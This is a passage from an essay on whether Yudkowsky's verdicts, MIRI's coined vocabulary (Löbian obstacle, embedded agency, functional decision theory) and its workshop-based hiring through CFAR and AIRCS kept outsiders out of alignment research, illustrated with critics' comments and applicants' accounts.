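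Yudkowsky did not think outsiders were incapable. He conceded that very talented people, especially those in their twenties who are interested and have done the reading, have better chances than a random person. He also wrote that in a world that survives, half the people going into string theory would have worked on alignment instead and made real progress.

Other passages in *AGI Ruin* are harsher. Yudkowsky says that reading his list can't make someone a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write it from scratch. He also says that he worked out the dangers with no prompting and finds it hard to feel hopeful about anyone who waited for a persuasive argument. Taken literally, this last remark rules out nearly every potential entrant, since most people learn about a problem by hearing arguments for it. One LessWrong commenter thought it fitted badly with Yudkowsky's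 own account of his early years, before he saw safety as a problem.

Nobody else had written such a list, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that nobody else could. This is weak evidence, because other researchers may have disagreed with the list or had more urgent work. Yudkowsky himself had put off writing it for about five years because he had other things to do.

### Adam Shimi's objection

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who also mentored newcomers, posted what he called a rant under *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He said he could break the taboo on criticising MIRI and Yudkowsky too harshly only when he was annoyed enough. He objected to Yudkowsky dismissing everyone else's work when MIRI's own theoretical research had, in his view, achieved nothing big enough to justify it. Because Yudkowsky had founded the field, Shimi said, newcomers who looked up his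 opinion came away thinking that nobody was doing anything valuable.

Shimi wrote that he had to explain "again and again to stressed-out newcomers" that they did not need to master model theory (a branch of mathematical logic) or decision theory. He had mentored three people who thought they needed advanced mathematics, although they were already capable of good work. He also believed that contempt for experiments had repelled machine-learning researchers for years and was one of the big reasons people hadn't wanted to work on alignment. As evidence he cited testimonials from such researchers, without naming them or saying how many.

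Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Shimi had misdescribed the verdict. He said Yudkowsky had not called everyone a faker, and that "fake", "pointless" and "predictable" are different complaints. Yudkowsky's main point, he said, was that the whole field, including MIRI, was falling far short of what survival required. Bensinger added that MIRI liked much of the research Shimi had cited as promising. MIRI was paying Armstrong and employing Evan Hubinger, and Yudkowsky had asked Bensinger to publicise John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Bensinger also defended people's right to say their own field is in a bad state, arguing that social pressure against saying so makes sciences unhealthy.

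Another commenter compared Yudkowsky to someone who wants to cure ageing and finds his new allies all proposing cancer treatments. The treatments might work, but people would still die of old age. Shimi answered that researchers such as Christiano and Hubinger were also working on the core problems, but with present-day machine learning in mind.

Rohin Shah thought Bensinger underestimated how MIRI looked from outside. Most of its public research concerned decision theory and logic, the people working on its one machine-learning agenda had left, and it rarely praised experiments. Shah did not particularly agree with Shimi's comments, but wasn't surprised that someone could honestly believe them.

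Shimi later apologised for his tone and for attacking MIRI's research. He had taken "fake" to mean that researchers were knowingly pretending, and now understood Yudkowsky to mean that their work was too weak to solve the problem. He still thought the field lost many people who were suited to experiments but gave up on alignment because they felt they had to learn advanced mathematics first. If an experienced alignment researcher could misread Yudkowsky's words as an accusation of fraud, newcomers probably could too.

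It is hard to say whether there was a taboo. Readers upvoted Shimi's comment, a couple of people messaged him to say they were annoyed too, and Bensinger publicly welcomed the exchange so that nobody would think criticism was unwelcome. But Bensinger also said that Shimi had made clearly false claims, and Shimi ended up apologising. A later commenter called the apology "an unhealthy obeisance" and accused Yudkowsky of writing in ways that exploit readers' intellectual insecurity.

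### Was the research predictable?

Predictability is the easiest of Yudkowsky's complaints to test, and several readers tried. One recalled that in 2018 Abram Demski of MIRI took about one sentence to describe and solve an easy version of wireheading, in which an AI tampers with its own reward. The reader thought a later DeepMind experiment mostly confirmed what Demski had written. The experiment had some value, in the reader's view, but Demski had made far more progress per hour of work.

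Another reader guessed that once authors have the main idea for a published paper, they can foresee the results of over 80% of the work behind it. Shah looked through his own AI papers and found only two where he could have predicted the results of the first algorithm he tried, and the reader withdrew the guess. Someone else asked why the complaint didn't apply to quantilization, since many ordinary alignment papers also contribute a new algorithm.

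Shah's check covers one person's papers, and Yudkowsky might have foreseen results that surprised Shah. If so, Yudkowsky could show it by writing down forecasts before the experiments are run. Without such forecasts, newcomers had only his word that he already knew what they would find.

### Whether the verdicts kept people away

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, warned Yudkowsky before publication that gloom can be self-fulfilling, since people who think AI companies can't cooperate won't try to get them to. Yudkowsky put the warning at the top of the transcript. The same could happen with recruitment, because a field whose members expect to fail will attract few people, which makes failure more likely.

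In the comments, one reader typed out a scream and then promised to be at the office, thinking about how to make progress fast enough. Another asked how to avoid being one of the people doing useless work. A third, assuming the prediction of doom was correct, proposed cancelling a subscription to cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. A fourth complained that such pessimism doesn't make anyone want to do anything. None of them wrote that they were leaving the field or had decided against entering it, but people who gave up on alignment had little reason to comment. Shimi's observations of his students are better evidence, although they are more about MIRI's general influence over several years than about any single statement.

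Even if Shimi was right, the effect on agent foundations is unclear. He said that some people were drawn to MIRI's older research because it was the only formal part of alignment, and that others felt unqualified because they lacked the mathematics. Contempt for experiments would therefore have pushed some newcomers towards agent foundations and others out of alignment. But by late 2021 Yudkowsky considered MIRI's theoretical work inadequate too, so newcomers could no longer avoid his criticism by choosing it.

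The relative sizes of agent foundations and experimental work are also evidence against Yudkowsky's verdicts having had a large effect. Arb Research's 2025 survey estimated that more than 500 people work on adjusting existing models, which is close to the kind of research he dismissed, but it named only eight people under agent foundations. Jobs and funding at AI companies explain much of this difference. The verdicts may have kept some people out of experimental work, but many others ignored them.

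If Yudkowsky's verdicts were right, they saved the people they discouraged from wasting years. Suppose his verdicts turned away 50 potential researchers. If one in a hundred would have done useful work, alignment probably lost no useful researchers, but if one in five would have, it lost about ten. He may have put off some kinds of people more than others. Yudkowsky wanted people who notice problems for themselves, and such people are less likely to quit because he tells them to. But established academics had good careers to return to, so they had the least reason to put up with his contempt.

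### Which predictions can now be checked

The prediction about geniuses is hard to check, because Yudkowsky's standard is whether research would help to align a superintelligent AI, which nobody can observe yet. If he is the judge, he can dismiss any outsider's success as irrelevant. A fairer test would follow accomplished people who have entered the field since 2022 and have reviewers rate their work and insiders' work without knowing who wrote it. For agent foundations, one could also count how often established researchers adopt a newcomer's concepts. Wentworth's natural abstractions would pass, since the topic has its own entry in the 2025 survey and Yudkowsky himself liked the work. But Wentworth was already writing on LessWrong, so his success is weak evidence of how a physicist who comes for $5 million would do.

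Yudkowsky's complaint that he had tried hard to replace himself and failed is easier to assess. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their own AI work will destroy the world, wrote that the AI safety community has a central figure, Yudkowsky, but no central argument. They thought that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, came closest to a standard case for doom. Soares had joined him in making that case, but critics still looked to Yudkowsky first. He would say that hardly anyone else has the ability, but we would also expect this result if he had spent years telling possible successors that their work was worthless.

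## Private vocabulary and publication outside academic journals

Yudkowsky's verdicts could discourage only people who had already heard of the field. A logician or economist whose work bears on agent foundations might never hear of it. Much of the field's writing appears on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, and uses terms that its authors coined. An academic who comes across it has to learn the terms, read the essays that regular readers already know, and decide whether a blog post with few references is worth the time.

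Academics may not be able to tell which ideas are new when a paper uses private vocabulary. A coined term can stand for a new idea, a new use of an old one, or an old idea that the author has rediscovered. People who recognise an old result under a new name may conclude that the author hasn't read the literature, and stop reading. Insiders also can't search for earlier work if they don't know what other people call it.

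### Four terms and their nearest relatives

The "Löbian obstacle" is named after Martin Löb, who published the theorem behind it in 1955. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. Before building a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms, it has to prove that the successor will do only what is provably safe, and that whatever is provably safe really is safe. But by Löb's theorem, the AI can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can prove outright. It would have to check every one of the successor's actions itself, which defeats the purpose of having a successor.

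One way around this is to give each successor weaker axioms. Suppose ordinary arithmetic is level 0. Level 1 adds the assumption that everything provable at level 0 is true, level 2 adds the same assumption about level 1, and so on. An AI at level 5 can trust a successor at level 4, but after five handovers the AI in charge is at level 0 and can't approve another. Logicians know this mathematics well. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, and it is a special case of Löb's theorem. Alan Turing studied towers of ever stronger theories in the late 1930s. MIRI's contribution was to ask how a machine could approve its own replacement, which logicians had no particular reason to ask.

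"Embedded agency" covers the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Most of these problems resemble ones that academics already study. Economists have studied bounded rationality, or how people decide with limited time and computing power, since Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s. Statisticians study what happens when none of the models under consideration is true, as is the case for any agent too small to hold a full description of its world. Handing a task to another agent resembles the principal-agent problem in economics, where an owner relies on a manager who knows more and has different goals. An economist usually takes the manager's goals as given and designs a contract, whereas an AI developer also tries to determine the AI's goals. The new claim in "embedded agency" is that all these problems arise because there is no clean boundary between agent and world.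 That is a fair reason to coin a term, but an economist searching for "bounded rationality" may never find the work that uses it.

Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, has the best case for a new name because the mathematics was new. Philosophers already called the difficulty it addresses the problem of logical omniscience. Its test involving traders builds on an argument Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti made in the 1920s and 1930s, that people's probabilities should not guarantee a bettor a profit. Garrabrant and his colleagues relaxed this requirement by counting only traders with limited computing power, and found an algorithm that meets it. They also presented the work to academics in familiar terms. Their 2017 paper has "logical non-omniscience" in its title and appeared at a conference on rationality and knowledge for logicians,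 economists and computer scientists.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is Yudkowsky and Soares's answer to Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles. Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Police arrest a woman and her clone. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. Causal decision theory recommends confessing, because it saves her one year if the clone stays silent and five if the clone confesses. The clone reasons the same way, so both serve five years. Under FDT, she asks what would happen if FDT recommended silence. The clone would follow the same recommendation, so both would serve one year.

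FDT closely resembles Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and a proposal in David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*. Schwarz points out that puzzles of this kind motivated both. A reader of his post mentioned a 1991 paper in which the philosopher John Leslie argued that if you have a perfect clone, killing a bird with a stone ensures that the clone does the same.

Under FDT, the woman supposes something about the theory's output, which is a mathematical fact, rather than about herself. This is the new part of FDT, and one of the parts that philosophers find hardest to accept. Schwarz did not see why she couldn't just suppose that she is the kind of person who stays silent, and he thinks the broader supposition has strange results. For example, a man might know that having a child would make his life miserable, but believe that his father faced the same choice and followed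 FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist and be miserable, so FDT recommends having the child.

### A referee's report on functional decision theory

Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal. He published an edited version of his report, partly to explain why their theory has a hard time gaining traction among philosophers. He called many of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts "gems", but had always struggled with Yudkowsky's writing on decision theory. He recommended that the journal let Yudkowsky and Soares resubmit after major revisions, but they had already revised the paper once, and the editors rejected it.

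Schwarz kept his objections to the theory separate from his reasons for not recommending publication. He considers some of FDT's advice "insane". For example, if you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, just once, FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people they expect to refuse. Schwarz replies that this is irrelevant when you are already being blackmailed. He is rarely convinced by published papers, and did not count his disagreement against this one. He did not recommend publication because, although he thought the paper made a significant point, he did not think it was clearly written, placed itself correctly in the existing literature or supported its main claims with coherent arguments.

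One complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares switched between asking what would happen if the agent took one box and what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. The answers can differ. If the box is transparent and empty, someone who takes it gets an empty box, whatever a predictor would have done had FDT given different advice.

A more technical complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares had not explained how to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it doesn't give. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If FDT actually recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two lets one derive both that the second box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged this as the main open question for their theory. Schwarz also objected that they had not mentioned Fisher or Gauthier, and that much of their criticism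 of rival theories was unoriginal or mistaken.

Schwarz denied that the paper failed because its authors were outsiders. Highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and he thought the paper could probably have been accepted after a few more rounds of major revisions. As the referee, he had an interest in making the rejection look fair. But his reasons are specific, and anyone with the manuscript could check whether it cited Fisher. A supervisor or colleague in a philosophy department would probably have caught the missing references before submission.

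Translating FDT into terms familiar to philosophers would not have been enough to win everyone over. Schwarz restated it that way and advised Yudkowsky and Soares to adopt his version, but he still thought the theory was wrong. William MacAskill, another academic philosopher, was also negative in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, which he wrote as a quick attempt to understand why some rationalists and academic decision theorists disagree, and meant as a sign of respect. More recently, a blogger who has argued with many rationalists about FDT complained in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that it is too underspecified to give real recommendations. These critics evidently understood the vocabulary, so their objections can't show how many other philosophers gave up because of it.

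In the comments under Schwarz's post, one reader argued that if the predictors in his examples were perfect, the situations where FDT does worse would nearly all be logically impossible. Schwarz answered that he had meant predictors who are sometimes wrong. Another reader told him about a rebuttal that people on LessWrong thought highly of. Schwarz read it and thought its author had misunderstood him.

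### Soares on explaining MIRI's work

In 2018, Nate Soares conceded much of the complaint about exposition. In a footnote to his post on MIRI's new research, he wrote that he and other senior staff had "never been particularly good at explaining what we're doing and why". He said the only change was that they were no longer making it a priority to try.

Soares also knew of nowhere in AI to publish a result of the form "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y". This is partly because Y usually sounds obvious once stated, so reviewers find it unimpressive. Authors can get round this by presenting Y as a technical achievement, but readers then don't learn why anyone wanted it. Soares admitted that all the papers he had written for academic publication did "a pretty bad job" of saying what had confused him and how the result helped, and he apologised. He repeatedly found deep misunderstandings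 when he talked to people who had tried to work out MIRI's motives from its papers.

Philosophy journals do publish work that replaces vague concepts with exact ones. Rudolf Carnap called this "explication", and many philosophers have made careers of it. Soares complained only about AI venues, and FDT's trouble at a philosophy journal did not concern practical use. Philosophers would, however, have expected MIRI to discuss existing philosophical work on the subject.

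Soares concluded that people weren't getting much from his explanations, so he would lose little by giving fewer. He compared MIRI's research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations on electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. Most scientists could wait for the equations, and he thought most researchers could wait until MIRI's ideas were clearer. He also suggested that isolated scientists may find it easier to develop new ways of thinking because they don't have to translate their ideas into other people's language. MIRI therefore encouraged its researchers to treat explaining their ideas as secondary, even in their public work.

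Translating private vocabulary takes time, but it is also how researchers learn that someone else has solved part of their problem. Maxwell could build on Faraday's notebooks because he could read them, while an academic who could do the same for agent foundations might never learn that MIRI's work exists. Soares knew that some outsiders cared about the same problems and invited them to get in touch or consider joining MIRI, but this helps only people who already know that they share MIRI's questions.

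### What academics told Marius Hobbhahn

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) is the broadest account of how academics react to this style of writing. It draws on 100 to 200 conversations with people ranging from bachelor's students to senior faculty, most of them doctoral students. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was then a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany. He met many of these people while presenting a poster at two events for machine-learning students, which had about 150 and 200 participants.

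Doctoral students and postdocs took papers seriously, even unreviewed ones, but tended not to take blog posts seriously. Hobbhahn advised speaking "in the language of academics" and starting with a technical problem, such as how to control a system that nobody understands, rather than with human extinction. Many people thought "AI safety" meant fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI, and he blamed the safety community for explaining itself badly. He also found that academics had done more relevant work than he had realised, and that safety researchers "sometimes reinvent the wheel".

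A commenter who was fairly new to LessWrong found that some terms on the site already had a different meaning in academia, while searches for other terms led only to LessWrong or blog posts. The commenter read the posts anyway and thought the situation was improving.

Clearer language seems to have changed people's opinions more than their careers. Most of the people Hobbhahn talked to were more open than he had expected, but even those who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed what they worked on. They knew that safety research might be hard to publish and could hurt their chances of an academic job. Many preferred to describe their existing research in terms that sounded more like safety research. Professors were the most dismissive, though he talked to only a handful. He drew his sample from his own contacts and audiences, and he discussed AI safety in general. A machine learning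 student can move into safety by studying how neural networks work inside, but would need years of different mathematics to enter agent foundations. The language barrier therefore probably matters even less when such a student decides whether to enter agent foundations.

Some safety researchers saw no need for an academic audience. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports the reasons researchers outside academia gave David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, for not publishing at machine-learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Krueger also wrote that some claims common on LessWrong had led established academics to think its users were confident because they knew so little.

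Publishing on a forum is easier for some outsiders. Anyone can write on LessWrong and may get detailed comments within days, whereas a philosophy journal might take months to reject the same piece. The Alignment Forum is harder to enter. According to Transformer, its moderators require new members to have earned "significant trust" from existing ones, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong, and a job in alignment is not enough. An unknown professor can submit a paper to a journal without first spending months building a reputation there, though the editor may reject it.

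### Counts of papers and collaborators

In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected and analysed existing alignment research. They found that the field was growing quickly, with several subfields emerging in parallel. They wrote that researchers spread their ideas across different media to share them faster, and that this focus on speed had made the field opaque and difficult for young researchers to enter. This explanation is plausible, but they did not study the people who gave up.

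In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied who writes papers with whom in AI safety and in AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as biased algorithms. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Leaving out anyone with only one paper, they found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities, far more than chance would produce. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities.

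These figures describe the split between safety and ethics, not the circle around MIRI. Roytburg and Miller left out forum posts and preprints, so they would have missed most of agent foundations. But they also measured each community separately, and found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with one another, compared with 68.2% for ethics researchers. AI ethics grew out of social science and critical theory, not Yudkowsky's work, yet it is almost as insular by this measure. A research community can evidently become this insular without MIRI's culture.

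In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues (2024) studied the AI safety community through its web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research and prize competitions. They argue that its members' shared moral convictions are tied to what they claim to know, and that outsiders need to understand this culture to evaluate those claims. Because the study interprets the wider AI safety community, it can't show whether the vocabulary of agent foundations turned anyone away. It would be more informative to count how often logicians, economists and philosophers cite MIRI's results, and to check whether they cite them more often when the results appear in their own journals.

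### MIRI's attempts to reach outsiders

For years, students had no textbook or similar reference where they could look up the vocabulary of agent foundations. All technical fields need their own words. Terms like "eigenvalue" and "Nash equilibrium" mean nothing to most people, but they save mathematicians and economists a great deal of time, and students can find them in textbooks.

"Embedded Agency" (2018), an illustrated series by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, explains the field's main problems with drawings and little mathematics. MIRI (2018) called it the "new core introductory resource" for agent foundations. The same newsletter announced Soares's post, which also explained MIRI's new policy of keeping research private by default. Newcomers therefore got their best introduction to the existing problems just as MIRI stopped sharing most of its new results.

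Garrabrant also published exercises for people who wanted to start. When people asked him what mathematics to study, he first said that introductory courses in every subfield had helped him much more than later courses. His second answer was to learn enough to understand all the fixed point theorems. A fixed point is a value that a rule leaves unchanged. Suppose a central bank announces the chance of a bank run, and the announcement frightens depositors, so the true chance is 20% plus half the announced figure. The only accurate announcement is 40%, because 20% plus half of 40% is 40%. An agent that predicts its own behaviour has a similar problem if the prediction affects what it does. Economists use a fixed point theorem to prove that games have Nash equilibria, so many of them already know some of the mathematics Garrabrant recommended. They could start on the exercises without reading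 the Sequences.

Some of the research also appeared in academic journals. In 2019 the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals, published "Cheating Death in Damascus", a defence of FDT by Soares and the academic philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. Its title comes from an old puzzle about a man in Damascus who knows that Death has predicted whether he will be there or in Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting in the predicted city. As soon as he settles on one city, causal decision theory recommends the other. FDT recommends staying in Damascus, since he will die either way and staying saves the cost of the journey.

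Philosophers were therefore willing to publish a defence of FDT that used that name and came from a MIRI author, when he worked with someone who knew their literature. MIRI could have sought more such co-authors, but by 2018 Soares was spending little time on papers. He said he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns how an AI can trust its successors, and promised a paper on it "soon. Or, at least, eventually".

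## Recruitment through workshops and personal networks

Anyone could study MIRI's published problems at home, but people who wanted to be paid to do so usually had to join MIRI, which preferred to hire researchers its staff already knew. That preference can keep outsiders away even if nobody rejects them for being outsiders. Suppose 1,000 people could do the research, and 100 of them belong to the rationalist community. If MIRI's staff have met 60 of those 100 and only 27 of the other 900, about 70% of their candidates come from a tenth of the people who could do the research.

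### From reader to researcher

In the mid-2010s Malo Bourgon, then a programme management analyst at MIRI, described how people got research jobs there. They usually began by working on one of MIRI's problems and finding it interesting. They then attended a MIRI workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area, a step he called essential. If that went well, they did contract research for MIRI, which could lead to a full-time job.

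People could start studying MIRI's research problems without knowing anybody in Berkeley. MIRI supported "MIRIx" study groups, which anyone could set up in their own city, and Bourgon said MIRI would notice members who did well. It also offered help to students writing a thesis on a related subject, and paid all the costs of attending its workshops, including flights from abroad. But people had to hear of MIRI first. Bourgon suggested advertising MIRIx groups to university departments, on LessWrong, or to local members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. LessWrong readers and effective altruists were likely to know about MIRI already.

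The MIRI Summer Fellows Program taught newcomers and helped MIRI find future staff. CFAR ran the first one in July 2015, advertised it on LessWrong and asked readers to share the notice. It lasted three weeks, and one reader objected that most people would already have made summer plans. The 2016 programme lasted 16 days. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016), its 14 participants ranged from undergraduates to startup founders and assistant professors. They began with a four-day CFAR retreat, then spent two days on MIRI's research agenda and three days doing research together, so they learned the community's habits of thought before showing MIRI what they could do.

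The summer events led to jobs. One full-time and two part-time MIRI researchers came from the 2015 fellows programme. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that Andrew Critch, a co-founder of CFAR, had joined as its fifth research fellow. MIRI was also about to hire Scott Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász, and it credited both hires to its fundraiser and a series of summer workshops. Garrabrant later led MIRI's agent foundations research.

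MIRI still hired theorists this way three years later. In November 2018 it advised people who wanted to work on agent foundations to join discussions on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or in a MIRIx group (MIRI, 2018). It said it generally filled these jobs with people it had got to know there, on visits or at events such as the summer programme.

There is a good case for hiring this way, because an employer learns more about a theorist from a few weeks of shared research than from a CV, especially in a field with few publications. Meeting people mattered even more after MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most new results private, because outsiders could no longer show their ability by building on its latest work. But this approach favours people who have free summers and enjoy the group's company. It could miss an excellent researcher, such as a logician with a job and small children, who can't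 spend three weeks in California.

MIRI also tried to meet established academics. In 2016 it held a 22-day colloquium with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, attended by more than 50 people from 25 institutions. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, gave the opening talk. One of the four weekend workshops was on models of agents, but the one on specifying preferences, or how to tell an AI what people want, attracted the most excitement. These academics had accepted MIRI's invitation, so its culture hadn't put them off, but they were more interested in a problem closer to ordinary AI research.

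Applications to the summer programme also grew, from 50 for 20 places in 2017 to over 170 for 30 places in 2018 (MIRI, 2018). There were places for about 18% of applicants in 2018, down from 40%. These figures are hard to reconcile with a culture that frightened nearly everyone away. They don't show whether MIRI was reaching outsiders, though, because it didn't publish the applicants' backgrounds, and most applicants may have been LessWrong readers.

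### Workshops for computer scientists

In December 2017 MIRI (2017) set a goal of hiring around ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers for its new experiments. To find them, MIRI and CFAR started AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of free four-and-a-half-day workshops. Participants discussed the dangers of AI, learned some of CFAR's techniques and met MIRI staff.

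According to MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), the workshops were open only to people Buck Shlegeris "arbitrarily" judged to be probably good enough for a technical job at MIRI. Shlegeris was a MIRI researcher who spent about half his time on recruitment and outreach. People could apply or nominate a friend. They needed no PhD, background in machine learning or research experience, but they had to be willing to move to Berkeley to work on the projects MIRI found most exciting.

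In 2019 an engineer with no contacts at MIRI could go through the following steps:

1. The applicant took an online test from Triplebyte, a company that assessed programmers for employers.
2. A MIRI researcher talked to the applicant twice for about an hour, first about their background and then about computer science.
3. The applicant spent two days on a programming task, for which MIRI paid.
4. The applicant attended an AIRCS workshop.
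5. Shlegeris consulted his colleagues and told the applicant their decision.

This route was more open than the one into agent foundations, because a stranger could begin by taking a test. But much depended on Shlegeris, who handled admissions to the workshops, did most of the technical interviews for engineers and chose who received MIRI's retraining grants. Some of his outreach was to people close to the community. He once toured the US East Coast with a group of effective altruists, visiting effective altruism groups and meetups for readers of *Slate Star Codex*, a blog popular with rationalists.

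Few participants went straight into jobs at MIRI. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported eight AIRCS workshops that year. One participant joined full-time, four became interns, and about ten had good prospects of joining within a year. Salamon later put the usual attendance at about 15, which would mean one immediate full-time hire from about 120 places. The workshops were also meant to interest people in AI safety more generally, and several participants went to other safety organisations, so this isn't necessarily a poor result. By December 2019, MIRI (2019) was reporting that its hires and job trials typically came from AIRCS.

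### CFAR and LessWrong as recruiting grounds

CFAR presented itself as an organisation that taught people to think better, but it also helped MIRI recruit. In October 2021, a commenter on Jessica Taylor's account of her time at MIRI estimated that CFAR was "about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI" and 40% something else, but said this could be wrong. Salamon, who led CFAR and sat on MIRI's board, replied that this had been true for the last few years, apart from an unclear period during the pandemic, but wasn't true any more. MIRI had abandoned the research for which CFAR had mostly been helping it recruit.

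This puzzled a reader who had seen people in the thread insist that CFAR and MIRI were completely different organisations. Someone who was leaving CFAR's staff around 2018 said that how separate they were depended on the year. Between 2015 and 2018, most of CFAR's effort had nothing to do with recruiting for MIRI, though it ran the summer fellows programme, and staff at its ordinary workshops kept their "eyes out" for people who might want to get more involved. AIRCS began as a mostly independent project that sometimes borrowed CFAR's logistical support, but between 2018 and 2020 it became one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. Salamon added that MIRI had paid AIRCS's direct expenses and lent it researchers.

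The 60% is a guess, and nobody said whether it referred to staff time, money or purpose. But Salamon was in a position to know roughly how CFAR spent its effort, and she had little to gain from agreeing, so recruitment for MIRI was probably a large part of CFAR's work from 2018 until the pandemic. During those years, people who already went to CFAR events had an advantage because MIRI staff could get to know them before they applied.

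Taylor made a similar claim about LessWrong, writing that in 2018 one of its moderators told her and others that it was primarily a recruiting funnel for MIRI and not a site for promoting rationality. Somebody else, who had been around in 2016 and 2017, told her that this was a common opinion. She named neither of them, and a common opinion about a site isn't evidence of what its owners intended. MIRI certainly used LessWrong to find people, as its advice to would-be theorists shows, but that doesn't establish that the site existed for recruitment. Without a statement from the people who ran LessWrong or documents about its aims, the moderator's remark shows only how one person there saw the site.

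### Arthur Milchior's visit to AIRCS

Arthur Milchior, a former postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory (the study of abstract computing machines), found MIRI through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel and the Sequences. He had also enjoyed a gathering of LessWrong readers in Europe. In February 2019 Yudkowsky shared a Facebook post by Shlegeris, who thought that every effective altruist working as a software engineer should apply to MIRI if they could imagine wanting to work there. Milchior wasn't quite an effective altruist or a software engineer, and he wasn't convinced that AI was as dangerous as MIRI believed. He decided to let MIRI judge whether he would be useful, and became a candidate for an internship.

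Shlegeris invited Milchior to an AIRCS workshop in California. Some other participants knew AI safety research well, while others were completely new to it. Milchior enjoyed much of the workshop, but he found it awkward to learn and be judged at the same time. In one exercise, participants worked on a personal problem. His biggest problem was that he needed a job, and the person helping him with it might also be asked whether to hire him. Another activity was "circling", in which people sit in a group and try to put their feelings into words. Milchior understood that he should be as honest as possible, though Shlegeris later called this a pretty bad description of circling.

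The situation made him less honest. He still didn't know what MIRI's programmers did, but felt it would be in bad taste to ask. He also wanted to know whether he had already lost his chance of an internship, but didn't ask because he thought asking would make one less likely. Newcomers have more basic questions than people who have followed the subject for years, so they are more likely to stay quiet and learn little if asking seems risky.

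A MIRI staff member told Milchior to treat the workshop as a place to meet people rather than a job interview. Half a week after it ended, Shlegeris wrote that MIRI didn't want to go further with him for now. In his reply to Milchior's account, Shlegeris confirmed that the decision had depended on the workshop. He considered Milchior really smart and a good programmer who had done well on the two-day task. But Milchior was "not that involved with the AI safety community", and Shlegeris had guessed beforehand that he didn't know enough about AI safety to be a good fit immediately. Inviting him had been a gamble that didn't work out, though Shlegeris still hoped he would stay in contact.

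Shlegeris agreed that the mixture of workshop and interview was awkward and wished he knew how to do it better. He believed that he had warned Milchior and that he was unusually open with applicants. Milchior said he might have forgotten a warning, but that it would have helped to know about the doubts over his background. He had thought MIRI might mainly want developers who liked working with rationalists and would give them time to learn the rest.

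Salamon thanked him for describing what had distressed him. She said that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting programme for MIRI, and that its organisers kept making small changes in response to feedback. He had reported that she told participants not to discuss AI safety with people who hadn't asked to hear about it. She replied that she usually followed that rule herself, with exceptions, but hadn't meant to impose it on anyone. Another reader thought the problem was common at rationalist and effective altruist gatherings, where people socialise with others who might later decide whether to employ or fund them.

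Milchior's experience is evidence both for and against the idea that MIRI was closed to outsiders. MIRI paid him to do a test task and brought him to California though it knew he was sceptical and had little background, which few employers would do. But passing the technical tests wasn't enough, and he lacked a view of AI risk that people usually acquired by reading and talking with the community. MIRI had a fair reason to want this, since someone who doubts that AI is dangerous may not choose useful safety research. But it is easy to confuse understanding the arguments with agreeing with them. A MIRI employee told Milchior that his questions showed he didn't really understand the risks, while a reader of his account thought he had understood the arguments rather well. Milchior also already knew the rationalist community, so a programmer who had never read Yudkowsky would have had even more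 to learn in five days.

### An applicant MIRI never contacted again

In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next*, a programmer named Viktoriya describes applying for a software job at MIRI from Russia in February 2020. She wanted to become a researcher eventually, and this looked like the easiest way in for a foreigner. Triplebyte told her that she did particularly well on its test. On the same day, Shlegeris rejected her but sent a list of tasks she could do to change his mind, each looking like about a week's work. She chose a set of exercises in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Shlegeris was impressed and said he would get back to her about the next steps.

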